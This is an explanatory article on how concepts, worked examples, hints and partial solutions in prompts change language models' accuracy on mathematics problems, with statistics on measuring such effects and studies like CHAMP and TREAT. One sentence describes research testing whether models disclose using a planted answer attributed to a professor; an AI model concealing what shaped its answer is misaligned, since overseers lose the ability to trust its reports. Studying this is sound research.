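# Concepts, worked examples and hints in the prompt: how they change language models' accuracy in mathematics

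## What is supplied before the problem, and what it is compared with

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what should follow the text it was given, which is called the prompt. A prompt for a mathematics problem can contain the problem alone or add something that may help, such as a theorem, a few similar problems with their solutions, a tip about the right approach, or the opening lines of the answer. These additions don't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, but they may change its accuracy, the share of problems it gets right. Accuracy may move by a few percentage points or by dozens, and sometimes it falls.

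People study hints partly to learn which kinds are worth the effort of writing. Hints can also help diagnose why a model fails. If adding one sentence turns a failure into a success, the model presumably had most of what the problem required and was not using it. Getting a model to show an ability it already has, without changing its weights, is called elicitation, and much of the debate over prompts in mathematics is about how much of the improvement elicitation explains.

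An experiment on how help in the prompt changes accuracy presents the same set of problems to a model in several fixed ways, called prompt conditions. The basic comparison is between a condition with help and the condition without it.

### One problem under five conditions

Mao, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *CHAMP*, published a set of competition problems with several kinds of help already written out for each. One problem asks for the smallest value that

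√((a+c)(b+d)) − √(ab) − √(cd) − 1

can take when a, b, c and d are non-negative. The answer is −1, and the solution runs to six steps:

1. Square the first root: (a+c)(b+d) = ab + ad + bc + cd.
2. Square the sum of the other two roots: (√(ab) + √(cd))² = ab + cd + 2√(abcd).
3. Subtract. The difference is ad + bc − 2√(abcd), which cannot be negative, because ad + bc ≥ 2√(ad·bc).
4. So the first square is at least as large as the second.
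5. Neither quantity is negative, so the same holds without the squares: √((a+c)(b+d)) ≥ √(ab) + √(cd).
6. The whole expression therefore never falls below −1, and it reaches −1 when a = b = c = d.

| Prompt condition | What the model receives | On this problem |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The problem and instructions, with no solved examples | The question, with a request to show the work before the answer |
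| Few-shot | Several worked examples (other problems with step-by-step solutions), then the problem | For instance, the smallest value of (a²+b²)/(a+b)² for positive a and b, worked through to 1/2 |
| Concept | The problem and a general fact, definition or theorem that applies to many problems | For non-negative x and y, (x+y)/2 ≥ √(xy), with equality only when x = y |
| Hint | The problem and guidance written for it alone, which does not state the answer | Compare √((a+c)(b+d)) with √(ab) + √(cd) by squaring both |
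| Partial solution | The problem and a portion of a correct solution to it | Steps 1–2 (a third) or steps 1–4 (two thirds) |

The concept in the table is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. It completes step 3, but only if the solver has already squared both sides and noticed that x should be ad and y should be bc. Mao and colleagues attach two more concepts to the problem: the expansion of (x ± y)², and the fact that √x ≥ √y exactly when x ≥ y. The hint provides the opening move but not the inequality needed afterwards. Two thirds of the solution leave little to do except take square roots and read off the minimum.

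Distinguishing a concept from a hint takes some judgement. Mao and colleagues classify proof by induction as a hint because the property to prove differs from problem to problem, even though the technique sounds like general knowledge. They also count small pieces of arithmetic as hints, such as 1985 mod 9 = 5, which save the model a calculation but don't suggest an idea.

The position of this material in the prompt also varies. CHAMP puts worked examples before the problem, formatted as earlier turns of a conversation in which the model appears to have solved them. It puts concepts, hints and partial solutions after the problem statement. The model receives all of this before it begins to answer.

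Other researchers use "hint" differently. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, gave models partial solutions as hints. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. One form of their hints is the first fraction of a reference solution, reworded to leave out the final answer. "Hint" has another meaning in research on whether models disclose how they reached an answer. Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025), in *Unspoken Hints*, put a final answer in the prompt, for example by attributing it to a respected professor, and checked whether the model reported using it.

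### CHAMP and the other test sets

CHAMP stands for Concept and Hint-Annotated Math Problems. Its 270 problems come from Arthur Engel's *Problem-Solving Strategies*, a classic training book for school competitions. There are 80 problems in number theory, 50 each on polynomials, sequences and inequalities, and 40 in combinatorics. Every problem requires a trick or a creative strategy. Many of Engel's originals ask for a proof, which is hard to grade automatically, so Mao and colleagues rewrote them to have checkable answers. In the example, they turned an inequality to prove into a question about the smallest value of an expression. The −1 in that expression matters because without it the answer would be 0, the most common numerical answer in the set.

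The three authors wrote out every solution in full, with an average of 6.0 steps. They annotated the problems with 54 concepts and 330 hints, marking the steps where each applies. There are more hints than concepts because, by definition, a hint belongs to one problem, while a concept can apply to many.

They then ran ten models under 17 prompts. Four of the prompts are the zero-shot prompt, five worked examples, the first third of the solution and the first two thirds. The others vary how the concept arrives:

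- no concept at all;
- the concept stated outright;
- a more general parent of it, such as the binomial theorem in place of the expansion of (x+y)²;
- its name only, which the model must first explain;
- the concept, for which the model must first invent an example;
- a solved problem that uses it;
- a misleading concept from the same branch of mathematics.

Each of these seven comes with and without hints, which makes fourteen. The version with neither concept nor hint is the same as the zero-shot prompt, so the total is 17.

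Each model solved each problem once per prompt, at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely continuation. It then summarized its answer in a sentence, and GPT-4 compared that sentence with the reference answer. When Mao and colleagues checked 500 cases by hand, the summaries and the grades were each right more than 97% of the time. Always guessing the most common answer of each type would score 33.0%, and several of the ten models scored lower. The models range from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo and date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are now out of date. The design is still useful because it holds the problems fixed while changing one kind of help at a time.

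Four other test sets recur in this research. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, has 12,500 competition problems in seven subjects, rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 15 questions to be answered in three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 questions by experts in dozens of subjects, and mathematics makes up about 45% of the text-only questions, by the count in *ReThinker* (2026).

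A test set is uninformative for a model that solves almost all or almost none of its problems. In November 2026, Van Adrichem and colleagues still used GSM8K for models that had only been pretrained, most of them small. They used AIME and Humanity's Last Exam for models with further training.

### Kinds of model, and kinds of score

A base model has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Given only a problem, it may not try to solve it, because on web pages another problem often comes next. An instruction-tuned model has had further training in following instructions; all ten models in CHAMP are of this kind. A reasoning model has been trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. This training usually uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes on the way to its answer,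 like the six steps above.

Models normally choose each next word partly at random, so a second attempt at the same problem can go differently from the first. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k the chance that at least one of k attempts is. When a model solves a problem with probability p, and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

which, as *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) puts it in a proof, is the complement of all k attempts failing. A problem that a model solves one time in ten has a pass@10 of about 65%.

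Nobody knows p exactly. Researchers therefore sample n attempts, with n at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n would all be wrong. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) credits this estimator to Chen and colleagues, who introduced it in their paper on Codex, a model for writing computer code. The score for a whole test set is the average over its problems.

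Averaging accuracy over problems hides how a model's successes are spread across them, which matters for the study of hints. Suppose two models both score 10% on a single attempt. One has a one-in-ten chance at every problem, while the other always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. With ten attempts per problem, the first model solves about 65% of the problems at least once, and the second still solves 10%. A hint that raises the first model's pass@1 may only make it more likely to produce solutions it would have found anyway with more attempts. The second model can improve only if the hint lets it solve problems that it never solves alone.

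### Where the two standard prompts came from

Few-shot prompting first became popular with pairs of questions and answers and no working in between. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In their illustration, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The plain prompt gives only the answer, 11, while theirs includes the steps: two cans of three make six, and five and six make 11. The model then has to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. It answered 27 after the plain example, but after the worked one it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

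Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight on four of their five sets of arithmetic word problems. Their baseline was a few-shot prompt whose examples gave only the answers. They did not report how the models scored when given only the problem.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, did, and they added a rival that needs no examples. They began the model's answer with the words "Let's think step by step", let it write its reasoning, and then prompted it a second time for the final answer. Their results on GSM8K with text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, were these:

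| Prompt | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Problem alone | 10.4% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 15.6% |
| Problem and "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% |
| Eight worked examples with reasoning | 48.7% |

The measured value of worked examples depends heavily on the baseline. Eight worked examples add 38 points over the problem alone, 33 points over examples that lack the reasoning, and 8 points over a five-word sentence that contains no mathematics. Two worked examples scored 41.3%, hardly more than the sentence.

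The baseline has also changed. In Kojima and colleagues' zero-shot condition, the prompt ended with words like "The answer is", so the model had to answer immediately. CHAMP's zero-shot prompt includes an instruction to show work first, and reasoning models are trained to do so whatever the prompt. Giving a model only the problem therefore handicapped it much more in 2022 than it does now, so a gain measured over that baseline in 2022 can't be assumed to hold for a current model.

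### What help can do

Help can raise accuracy by supplying knowledge the model lacks. A solver who has never met the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means may well get stuck at step 3 of the example, and a model could get stuck in the same way if it doesn't know an obscure theorem. Such gaps are less plausible in school mathematics. Mao and colleagues expected their models to have already learned the concepts in CHAMP during pretraining.

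Help can also select among things the model already knows. A model that can expand (x+y)² already knows how to square both sides, but a hint can identify this as the step to take here, rather than calculus, substitution or trying out numbers. *HintMR* (2026) describes a small model that took correct steps but stalled because it never used the constraint that picks out the right solution. With hints, it took the right algebraic path. However, choosing an approach for a model does not ensure that the model can carry it out. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) found that a model can fail to execute a strategy that is relevant to the problem.

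Help can also trigger a way of working that the model is capable of but does not start unprompted, such as reasoning in steps. The clearest example is "Let's think step by step", because it is the same for every problem. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, it raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. When Kojima and colleagues replaced it with a remark about a good restaurant nearby, accuracy was 17.5%. The remark was a control condition, meaning help of the same form without the relevant content, and it showed that not just any extra sentence would have produced the gain.

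Training may now do much of that triggering. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that base models can already reason and that reasoning models learn when to do it, although it also finds that what reasoning models learn depends on whether they trained by reinforcement learning or by imitating another model's solutions. If the thesis is broadly right, a prompt that only triggers reasoning should do little for a reasoning model. Mao and colleagues suspected that even instruction-tuned models may need no examples to enter a "problem-solving mode" when the instruction is clear.

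One piece of help often works in several ways. A worked example might state an unfamiliar inequality, suggest that it is relevant and show a careful layout. A partial solution gives the approach and completes some of the steps, leaving fewer to get wrong. Experimenters separate these effects by changing the help and measuring accuracy. If an unrelated worked example helps as much as a related one, the gain comes from the trigger. If the name of a theorem helps as much as its full statement, the model had learned the theorem but not connected it to the problem. If only the full statement helps, the model probably had not learned the theorem.

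## How the effect is measured and what distorts it

The estimated effect of a piece of help is the model's accuracy on each problem with the help minus its accuracy without it, averaged over all the problems. If the model attempts each problem once with the help and once without, each difference is +1 (right only with the help), −1 (right only without it) or 0.

The average would come out a little differently on another set of problems, or on a second run over the same set. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing it from the differences themselves:

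SE = √(Var(d) / n),

where d is the difference on one problem, Var(d) is the variance of the differences and n is the number of problems. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. By convention, an effect is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, because luck alone would produce one that large only 5% of the time.

### A worked calculation

GPT-4 solved 113 of CHAMP's 270 problems (41.9%) without concepts or hints, 116 (43.0%) with the relevant concepts stated, and 140 (51.9%) with hints. The concepts therefore added 1.1 percentage points and the hints 10.0.

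The standard error depends on how many problems changed outcome in either direction, and the tables that Mao and colleagues published give only totals. Suppose that 61 problems changed with each kind of help:

| Help | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Effect | Standard error | Effect ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 32 | 29 | +1.1 points | 2.9 points | 0.4 |
| Hints | 44 | 17 | +10.0 points | 2.8 points | 3.5 |

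On these figures, the hints clearly helped. The effect of the concepts is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.6 to +6.8 points, so they may have helped a fair amount, done nothing or done some harm.

The number 61 is an assumption, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. At least three problems must have changed with concepts. If only three did, all from wrong to right, the effect would still be only 1.7 standard errors. If success with hints were unrelated to success without them, about 136 problems would have changed, and the effect of the hints would still be 2.3 standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to √(p(1−p)/n), where p is one model's accuracy. The assumption also fits this rule of thumb, which gives 3.0 points for GPT-4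 alone on CHAMP.

In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K with eight worked examples and with none. The model got 92 problems wrong only without the examples and 91 wrong only with them, so the two scores differ by one problem although 183 outcomes changed. The standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, so even a test set this large can't rule out that the examples raised or lowered accuracy by a point or two.

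Any alteration to a prompt may turn some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong, so those 183 changes do not show that the examples helped with 92 problems and spoiled 91. One check is to run the same condition twice and count how many answers change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model.

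### How many problems, and how many attempts

An estimated effect varies for two reasons. Help is worth more on some problems than on others, so the choice of problems matters, and a model's answers are partly random. Repeated attempts reduce only the second kind of noise. With K attempts per problem in each condition, Miller's formula becomes

SE = √((ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / n),

where ω² is the variance of the true effect from problem to problem, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the average variances of a single attempt's score without and with help.

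Miller calculates the smallest difference an experiment would detect 80% of the time. In one example with 198 problems, it is 13.2 points with one attempt per problem and 7.5 points with ten. More than ten attempts reduce it only slightly. Under similar assumptions, an experiment needs 969 problems to detect a 3-point difference, even if the answers have no randomness. By the same standard, one run over CHAMP's 270 problems can detect an effect of about 8 points, so it was unlikely to show whether concepts raise accuracy by a point or two.

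AIME scores are much noisier. Researchers usually combine a year's two exams, which gives 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. For a model that scores 50%, Wang's rule gives a standard error of 9.1 points on a single run, so a 15-point gain from a hint would not be statistically significant.

These scores can vary considerably from one run to the next. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 ten times on AIME 2024. It averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. On 500 problems from MATH, the same model's standard deviation was 0.3 points. They recommend at least ten runs for a test as small as AIME.

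Averaging over several attempts does not entirely remove random variation in scores. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) averaged Qwen3-1.7B's AIME 2024 scores over eight attempts per problem, but the model still scored 43.8%, 47.5% and 42.9% with three different random seeds (the numbers that start off the random choices). Scores vary less with 64 attempts per problem. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) repeated such runs for four models on AIME 2024 and 2025 without changing anything, and the scores moved by at most 1.4 points.

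Enough attempts will therefore measure the effect on those 30 problems precisely, but they can't show whether it would carry over to other problems. Wang found that, on 500 problems from MATH, the choice of problems typically contributed less than half as much to the standard error as the randomness of the answers. If AIME is similar, unlimited attempts could still leave a standard error of up to 4 points. It may well be lower when comparing two prompts on one model, because their results should agree more closely than those of two models.

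Setting the temperature to 0, as in CHAMP, is a way to reduce randomness with less computation, but Miller advises against it because it can increase the variance between problems. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single word, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, it always answers correctly where that chance was above one half and always incorrectly where it was below. This removes the randomness in each answer but triples the variance between problems, from 1/12 to 1/4. A hint that raised the chance from 45% to 55% would then appear to turn certain failure into certain success, while one that raised it from 5% to 45% would appear to have no effect. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also notes that larger models' answers can vary even at temperature 0.

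### The wording of the prompt

The wording of a prompt condition is also one choice among many. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested five paraphrases of its instructions with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 MATH problems, and accuracy changed only modestly. Zhu and colleagues moved the instruction from after the question to before it, which changed AIME scores by less than 2 points. They also found that scores differed by up to 3.9 points between published versions of the same AIME problems, which differ in how they describe the figures.

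A model's average accuracy can stay the same while its results on individual problems change. *CombEval* (2026) gave models counting problems in an automatically generated wording and in a natural rewrite. Each model was about equally accurate on both versions, but DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash solved both versions of a problem noticeably less often than they solved either one. For GPT-5.5 the drop was only 0.76%, so this source of noise may be shrinking in the strongest models.

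Shifts of a point or two are small compared with the effect of hints in CHAMP, but they are as large as the effect of concepts. A careful experimenter would write several versions of each condition and average the results. Because versions of the same problem are not independent evidence, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions rather than single paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

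### When the grading script misreads the answer

Testing more problems or sampling more attempts does not remove an error that favours one condition. Grading scripts can introduce such an error when they extract the final answer from the model's working. Cheng and colleagues found that widely used scripts for GSM8K took the last number in the output. This suited responses that followed the standard worked examples, which end with "So the answer is" and a number. Models that saw no examples often followed the instruction to put the answer in a LaTeX box, and the scripts frequently marked these answers wrong. For example, if the box contains 18 and a closing remark mentions 3 days, such a script grades the 3.

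Worked examples therefore seemed to improve the models' mathematics. When Cheng and colleagues changed the script to read the number in the box, the zero-shot score rose above all the few-shot scores. This comparison was uneven because they had corrected only the zero-shot score. When they used the corrected script for every condition, recent strong models, such as the larger ones in the Qwen2.5 series, did about as well or worse with eight examples than with none, while some older and weaker models still gained.

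The researchers also replaced the text of the examples with "xxx". Under the old script, examples that kept only the phrase "So the answer is" and its ending still raised the score. When these were removed too, accuracy fell back to the zero-shot level, so much of the apparent benefit had come from the answer format.

Prompts that break the answer format still distort measured accuracy. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a method that improves a model by skipping or repeating some of its layers. The original prompt asked for the answer in a box and showed a box containing the word "ANSWER". The original setup also cut the output off after 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). On 10,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder instead of giving an answer 43.8% of the time. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.1% because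 99.5% of its outputs had no box, but it scored 22.6% with another prompt. On the original test problems, the method improved accuracy only where the first prompt had broken the format.

A hint or an example could raise measured accuracy without improving the model's mathematics, by getting the model to write its answer where the grading script can read it. Better grading reduces this risk. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions, extracts the boxed answer, uses computer algebra to check whether it equals the correct one, and has a second language model judge whether the two are equivalent.

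### Right answers from wrong solutions

Final answers may not show the full effect of help, even when they are read correctly. Mao and colleagues hand-graded the full solutions of four models, each on a different quarter of the CHAMP problems, and marked the first wrong step. They graded solutions to the problem alone and to the problem with both its concepts and its hints.

| Model | Correct final answer, alone | Correct final answer, with help | Fully correct solution, alone | Fully correct solution, with help |
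|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.3% | 32.8% | 6.0% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4 | 54.4% | 52.9% | 17.6% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56.7% | 68.7% | 22.4% | 44.8% |
| PaLM 2 Medium | 19.1% | 14.7% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Help did not increase the number of problems GPT-4 answered correctly, which was 37 of 68 without help and 36 with it. But the number of fully correct solutions nearly doubled, from 12 to 23, because fewer of the correct answers came from solutions that contained an error (25 without help and 13 with it).

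Lucky guesses shrink the measured effect of help. Suppose a model guesses correctly on a third of the problems it can't solve, and help enables it to solve 12 more in every 100. It would have guessed four of those 12 correctly anyway, so its final-answer accuracy rises by only 8 points. CHAMP leaves a lot of room for lucky guesses, since guessing common answers is enough to score 33.0%. Guessing matters much less on AIME, where each problem has a thousand possible answers.

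GPT-4's score was also flat partly because of which problems happened to be in its quarter. Over all 270 problems, the same help raised its final-answer accuracy from 41.9% to 53.0%. The gain in fully correct solutions is less likely to be due to chance. It is between 2 and 3.5 standard errors, depending on how many solutions changed in each direction.

The reasoning models of 2025 still reached correct answers more often than correct solutions, although the size of the gap varied. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people grade the reasoning behind models' final answers to competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when the proof also had to be correct, and o3 lost almost 30%. Hand grading is slow, and it is also noisy. Two judges grading the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, from which Dekoninck and colleagues estimate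 that each judge is wrong about one time in twenty.

### Controls for a sound comparison

Both conditions need the same sampling settings, such as temperature, which control the random choice of words. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing only the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points, and that even changing the hardware moved it by up to 8 points on AIME 2024. A dispute over whether concepts proposed by a model improve its answers centres on unequal sampling settings.

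The token budget should also be equal, and large enough for the model to finish. Under a tight limit, help that only shortens the solution can be mistaken for help with the mathematics. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* found a similar effect in Qwen3-32B, whose accuracy rose when a change to its layers made it answer before the 50-token cut-off. Some kinds of help make the model write more, as in the two CHAMP conditions that begin with an explanation or an invented example. A fair baseline for such help gives the model only the problem and lets it use as many tokens.

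A control condition should supply generic or unrelated help of about the same length as the real help. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) tests prompts that list common types of reasoning error. One of its baselines is only a request that the model pay particular attention to its reasoning. If the list does no better than that request, naming the types of error has no added benefit.

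Unrelated help can lower accuracy, though. GPT-4 Turbo solved 58.1% of the CHAMP problems with no concept, 57.0% with the right concept and 51.9% with a misleading one. The right concept seems to add about 5 points when compared with the misleading one, but accuracy was about 1 point higher with the problem alone. An experiment should therefore include both baselines.

Help can also give the answer away. Researchers who supply a worked solution usually remove its final answer, but *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) notes that olympiad solutions make the task easier even without it. A simple check for this is to give the model the help without the problem and see how often it produces the right answer.

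Choosing the comparison after seeing the results can also mislead. Mao and colleagues tried five ways of supplying a concept and highlighted the best one for each model. For GPT-4 without hints, the best was a solved problem that uses the concept, with 43.7% accuracy. The standard error is near 3 points, so even if all five methods were equally useless, the best of them would probably score slightly higher than the zero-shot prompt.

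The test problems should not have appeared in the model's training data. A model that has memorized an answer can give it with or without help, which makes the help look useless. A hint based on the published solution might also prompt the model to recall that solution, which would look like skilful use of the hint. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have seen Engel's original problems, and they hoped that rewriting the problems would reduce the effect of this. Problems from new competitions are safer. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that two models with extra reinforcement learning, II-Thought and FastCuRL, beat their starting model on AIME 2024, but the gains did not carry over significantly to the 2025 exam.

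## Naming the concept or theorem a problem needs

To solve a problem with a theorem, a model must recall the theorem, recognise that it applies, and execute it by matching its variables to the quantities in the problem and doing the algebra or arithmetic. If the prompt tells the model to use the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the model no longer has to recognise that the inequality applies. If the prompt also writes the inequality out, the model doesn't have to recall it either. In both cases the model still has to execute it.

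A rough formula gives the most that such help can add. Suppose there is only one route to the answer. Let r be the chance that the model recalls the theorem, s the chance that it then recognises that the theorem applies, and e the chance that it then executes it correctly. The model solves the problem with probability rse. Supplying the theorem raises r and s to 1, so the gain is

e − rse = e(1 − rs).

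If rs is 0.5 and e is 0.9, accuracy rises by 45 points. If rs is 0.9 and e is 0.5, it rises by only 5, even though the model starts at 45% in both cases. When naming a theorem has little effect, the model may already have known which theorem to use and gone wrong later.

GPT-3.5 did this in a solution that Mao and colleagues reproduce. The problem asks for the smallest value, for positive x, y and z, of

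x²/y² + y²/z² + z²/x² − (y/x + z/y + x/z).

GPT-3.5 used the inequality of means to show that the three squares add up to at least 3, and that the three terms in the bracket do too. It then subtracted 3 from 3 and answered 0. The answer is right, but the subtraction doesn't prove it, because the bracket can be larger than 3. The same inequality does work when applied to pairs of squares. With a = x/y, b = y/z and c = z/x, the expression becomes a² + b² + c² − ab − bc − ca, and adding a² + b² ≥ 2ab to the two similar inequalities shows that it is never negative. Naming the theorem would not have helped, because GPT-3.5 used the right theorem but applied it to the wrong quantities.

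### Five ways to supply a concept

Mao and colleagues' 2024 experiment on CHAMP is the most detailed comparison of ways to supply a concept. These are the accuracies without hints for six of the ten models. Under "recalled by name" and "invented example", the model wrote the explanation or the example itself, in a separate round of conversation before the problem:

| Model | No concept | Stated | General form | Recalled by name | Invented example | Solved problem |
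|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.1% | 57.0% | 55.6% | 51.1% | 55.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4 | 41.9% | 43.0% | 42.6% | 40.0% | 42.2% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.8% | 40.0% | 37.0% | 40.0% | 38.1% | 37.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.5% | 28.5% | 28.1% | 33.0% | 30.4% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.1% | 23.0% | 24.1% | 24.8% | 20.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.5% | 7.8% | 8.1% | 6.7% | 9.3% | 10.0% |

No method was best for every model. The five methods changed average accuracy across the ten models by −0.2 to +1.0 points. Weak models did not clearly gain more than strong ones, though they would have if they had often lacked the concepts.

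GPT-4 Turbo did worse with all five methods. Mao and colleagues suggest that a concept can conflict with the approach a model would otherwise have taken. That is plausible, but the five falls are weaker evidence than they look, because they are all measured against the same baseline run. If that run's score of 58.1% was lucky, every method would appear to lower accuracy. The largest fall, 7 points, is about 2.3 standard errors. Among 50 comparisons (five methods on each of ten models), one or two differences of that size would not be surprising.

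The pattern for GPT-4 Turbo reversed when the prompt also contained hints. It scored 62.2% with hints alone and between 63.0% and 65.9% with hints and concepts. Perhaps a concept is more useful once a hint has supplied a plan it fits into. But these five gains are also all measured against the same score, and the largest is only 3.7 points.

The averages also slightly understate the effect of a concept, because some CHAMP problems have hints but no concepts, and for those the "stated" prompt was identical to the plain one. If a fifth of the problems were like this, a measured gain of 1.1 points would mean a gain of about 1.4 points on the problems that had concepts, which is still small.

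### Reciting a theorem and using it

The CHAMP results give some reason to think that recall was not the problem. Giving the model a statement of the concept was on average only about one point better than naming the concept and asking the model to explain it, so the models' own explanations seem to have been almost as useful as the correct statement.

In *CORE*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested recall more directly. They translated a Chinese algebra textbook into English, gave GPT-4o the book's multiple-choice exercises, and picked out the ones it failed because of conceptual errors. When they asked it to describe the concept behind each of these exercises, it gave a correct and full description in most cases.

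One example is the Rational Root Theorem. If a fraction p/q in lowest terms is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, then p divides the constant term and q divides the leading coefficient. For instance, 2x − 3 has the root 3/2, and 3 divides the constant term while 2 divides the leading coefficient. GPT-4o stated the theorem correctly but misjudged a question that swapped the numerator and denominator.

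This was an informal check, and Gao and colleagues give no rate for it. Their follow-up question also named the concept. GPT-4o could evidently recall a definition when given its name, but it may not have thought of it while working on the exercise. The failures could have come from not recognizing which concept was needed or from not applying it correctly.

For a larger test, Gao and colleagues had another model write multiple-choice questions from the textbook's 236 concept descriptions. GPT-4o filtered the questions for quality, leaving 1,110. They then made three more versions of each question by shuffling the answer options. In what they call robust evaluation, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers all four versions correctly.

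| Model | Single attempt, original order | Single attempt, all four orders | Majority vote, original order | Majority vote, all four orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B | 74.3% | 45.9% | 87.0% | 76.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 57.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.8% | 20.3% | 70.9% | 46.8% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow shortcuts instead of understanding the concepts. The scoring rule makes this hard to establish, because a model that answers partly at random will score lower when it has to answer all four versions of a question correctly, even if the order of the options doesn't affect it. If a model always answered 40% of the questions correctly and had a 57% chance on each of the others, whatever the order, it would score 74% on the original questions. It would score 46% on all four versions, since 0.57⁴ is about 0.11. Both scores almost exactly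 match those of Qwen2-Math-7B.

Taking a majority vote over several attempts removes much of this randomness and shrinks Qwen2-Math-7B's drop from 28 points to 11. The other two models still lose about 25 points, so they probably are sensitive to the order of the options. That sensitivity may have nothing to do with algebra, since a model that tends to choose the first option would lose points on history questions too. One could test this by shuffling the options of questions that require no mathematics, or by asking the same algebra questions without options.

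### Recognising a theorem in disguise

A theorem can be hard to recognise when a problem presents it in an unfamiliar form. In *TREAT*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) tested this by rewriting theorems as equivalent statements and asking models to name them. One of their methods replaces a ≤ b with the claim that (b − a − s)² has a minimum of 0 over all s ≥ 0. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means then becomes the claim that the minimum of ((x+y)/2 − √(xy) − s)² over s ≥ 0 is 0, which has no inequality sign between the two means.

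The test has 960 such statements, six for each of 160 theorems. The models had reported knowing all of these theorems in standard form. They were given only the rewritten statement, with no list of candidates, and could answer "NONE". GPT-5.4 Pro named the right theorem 60.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52.5%, and GPT-OSS 120B 11.2%. GPT-OSS 120B answered "NONE" to 831 of the 960 statements, whereas GPT-5.4 Pro was as likely to name a wrong theorem as to answer "NONE".

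These results suggest, with some reservations, that recognition can fail even when recall is intact. Mazdarani and Toxtli relied on the models' own reports of which theorems they knew and did not grade the accompanying short descriptions. Naming a theorem is a different task from using it, since a student may use the inequality of means correctly without remembering its name. Competition problems also rarely obscure a theorem by adding a minimisation over an extra variable.

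If recognition is the obstacle, a hint about the relevant area of mathematics should help. Mazdarani and Toxtli gave three models a second try at statements for which the models had answered "NONE" or produced unusable output. In one condition they only asked again, and in another they also named the area. They also tried both conditions on 960 statements that had been altered to be false or invalid, for which "NONE" was the right answer.

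| Model | First try | Asked again | Asked again, area named | False theorems, asked again | False theorems, area named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 46.9% | 74.9% | 77.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.8% | 60.8% | 70.1% | 93 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.0% | 58.3% | 63.1% | 185 | 329 |

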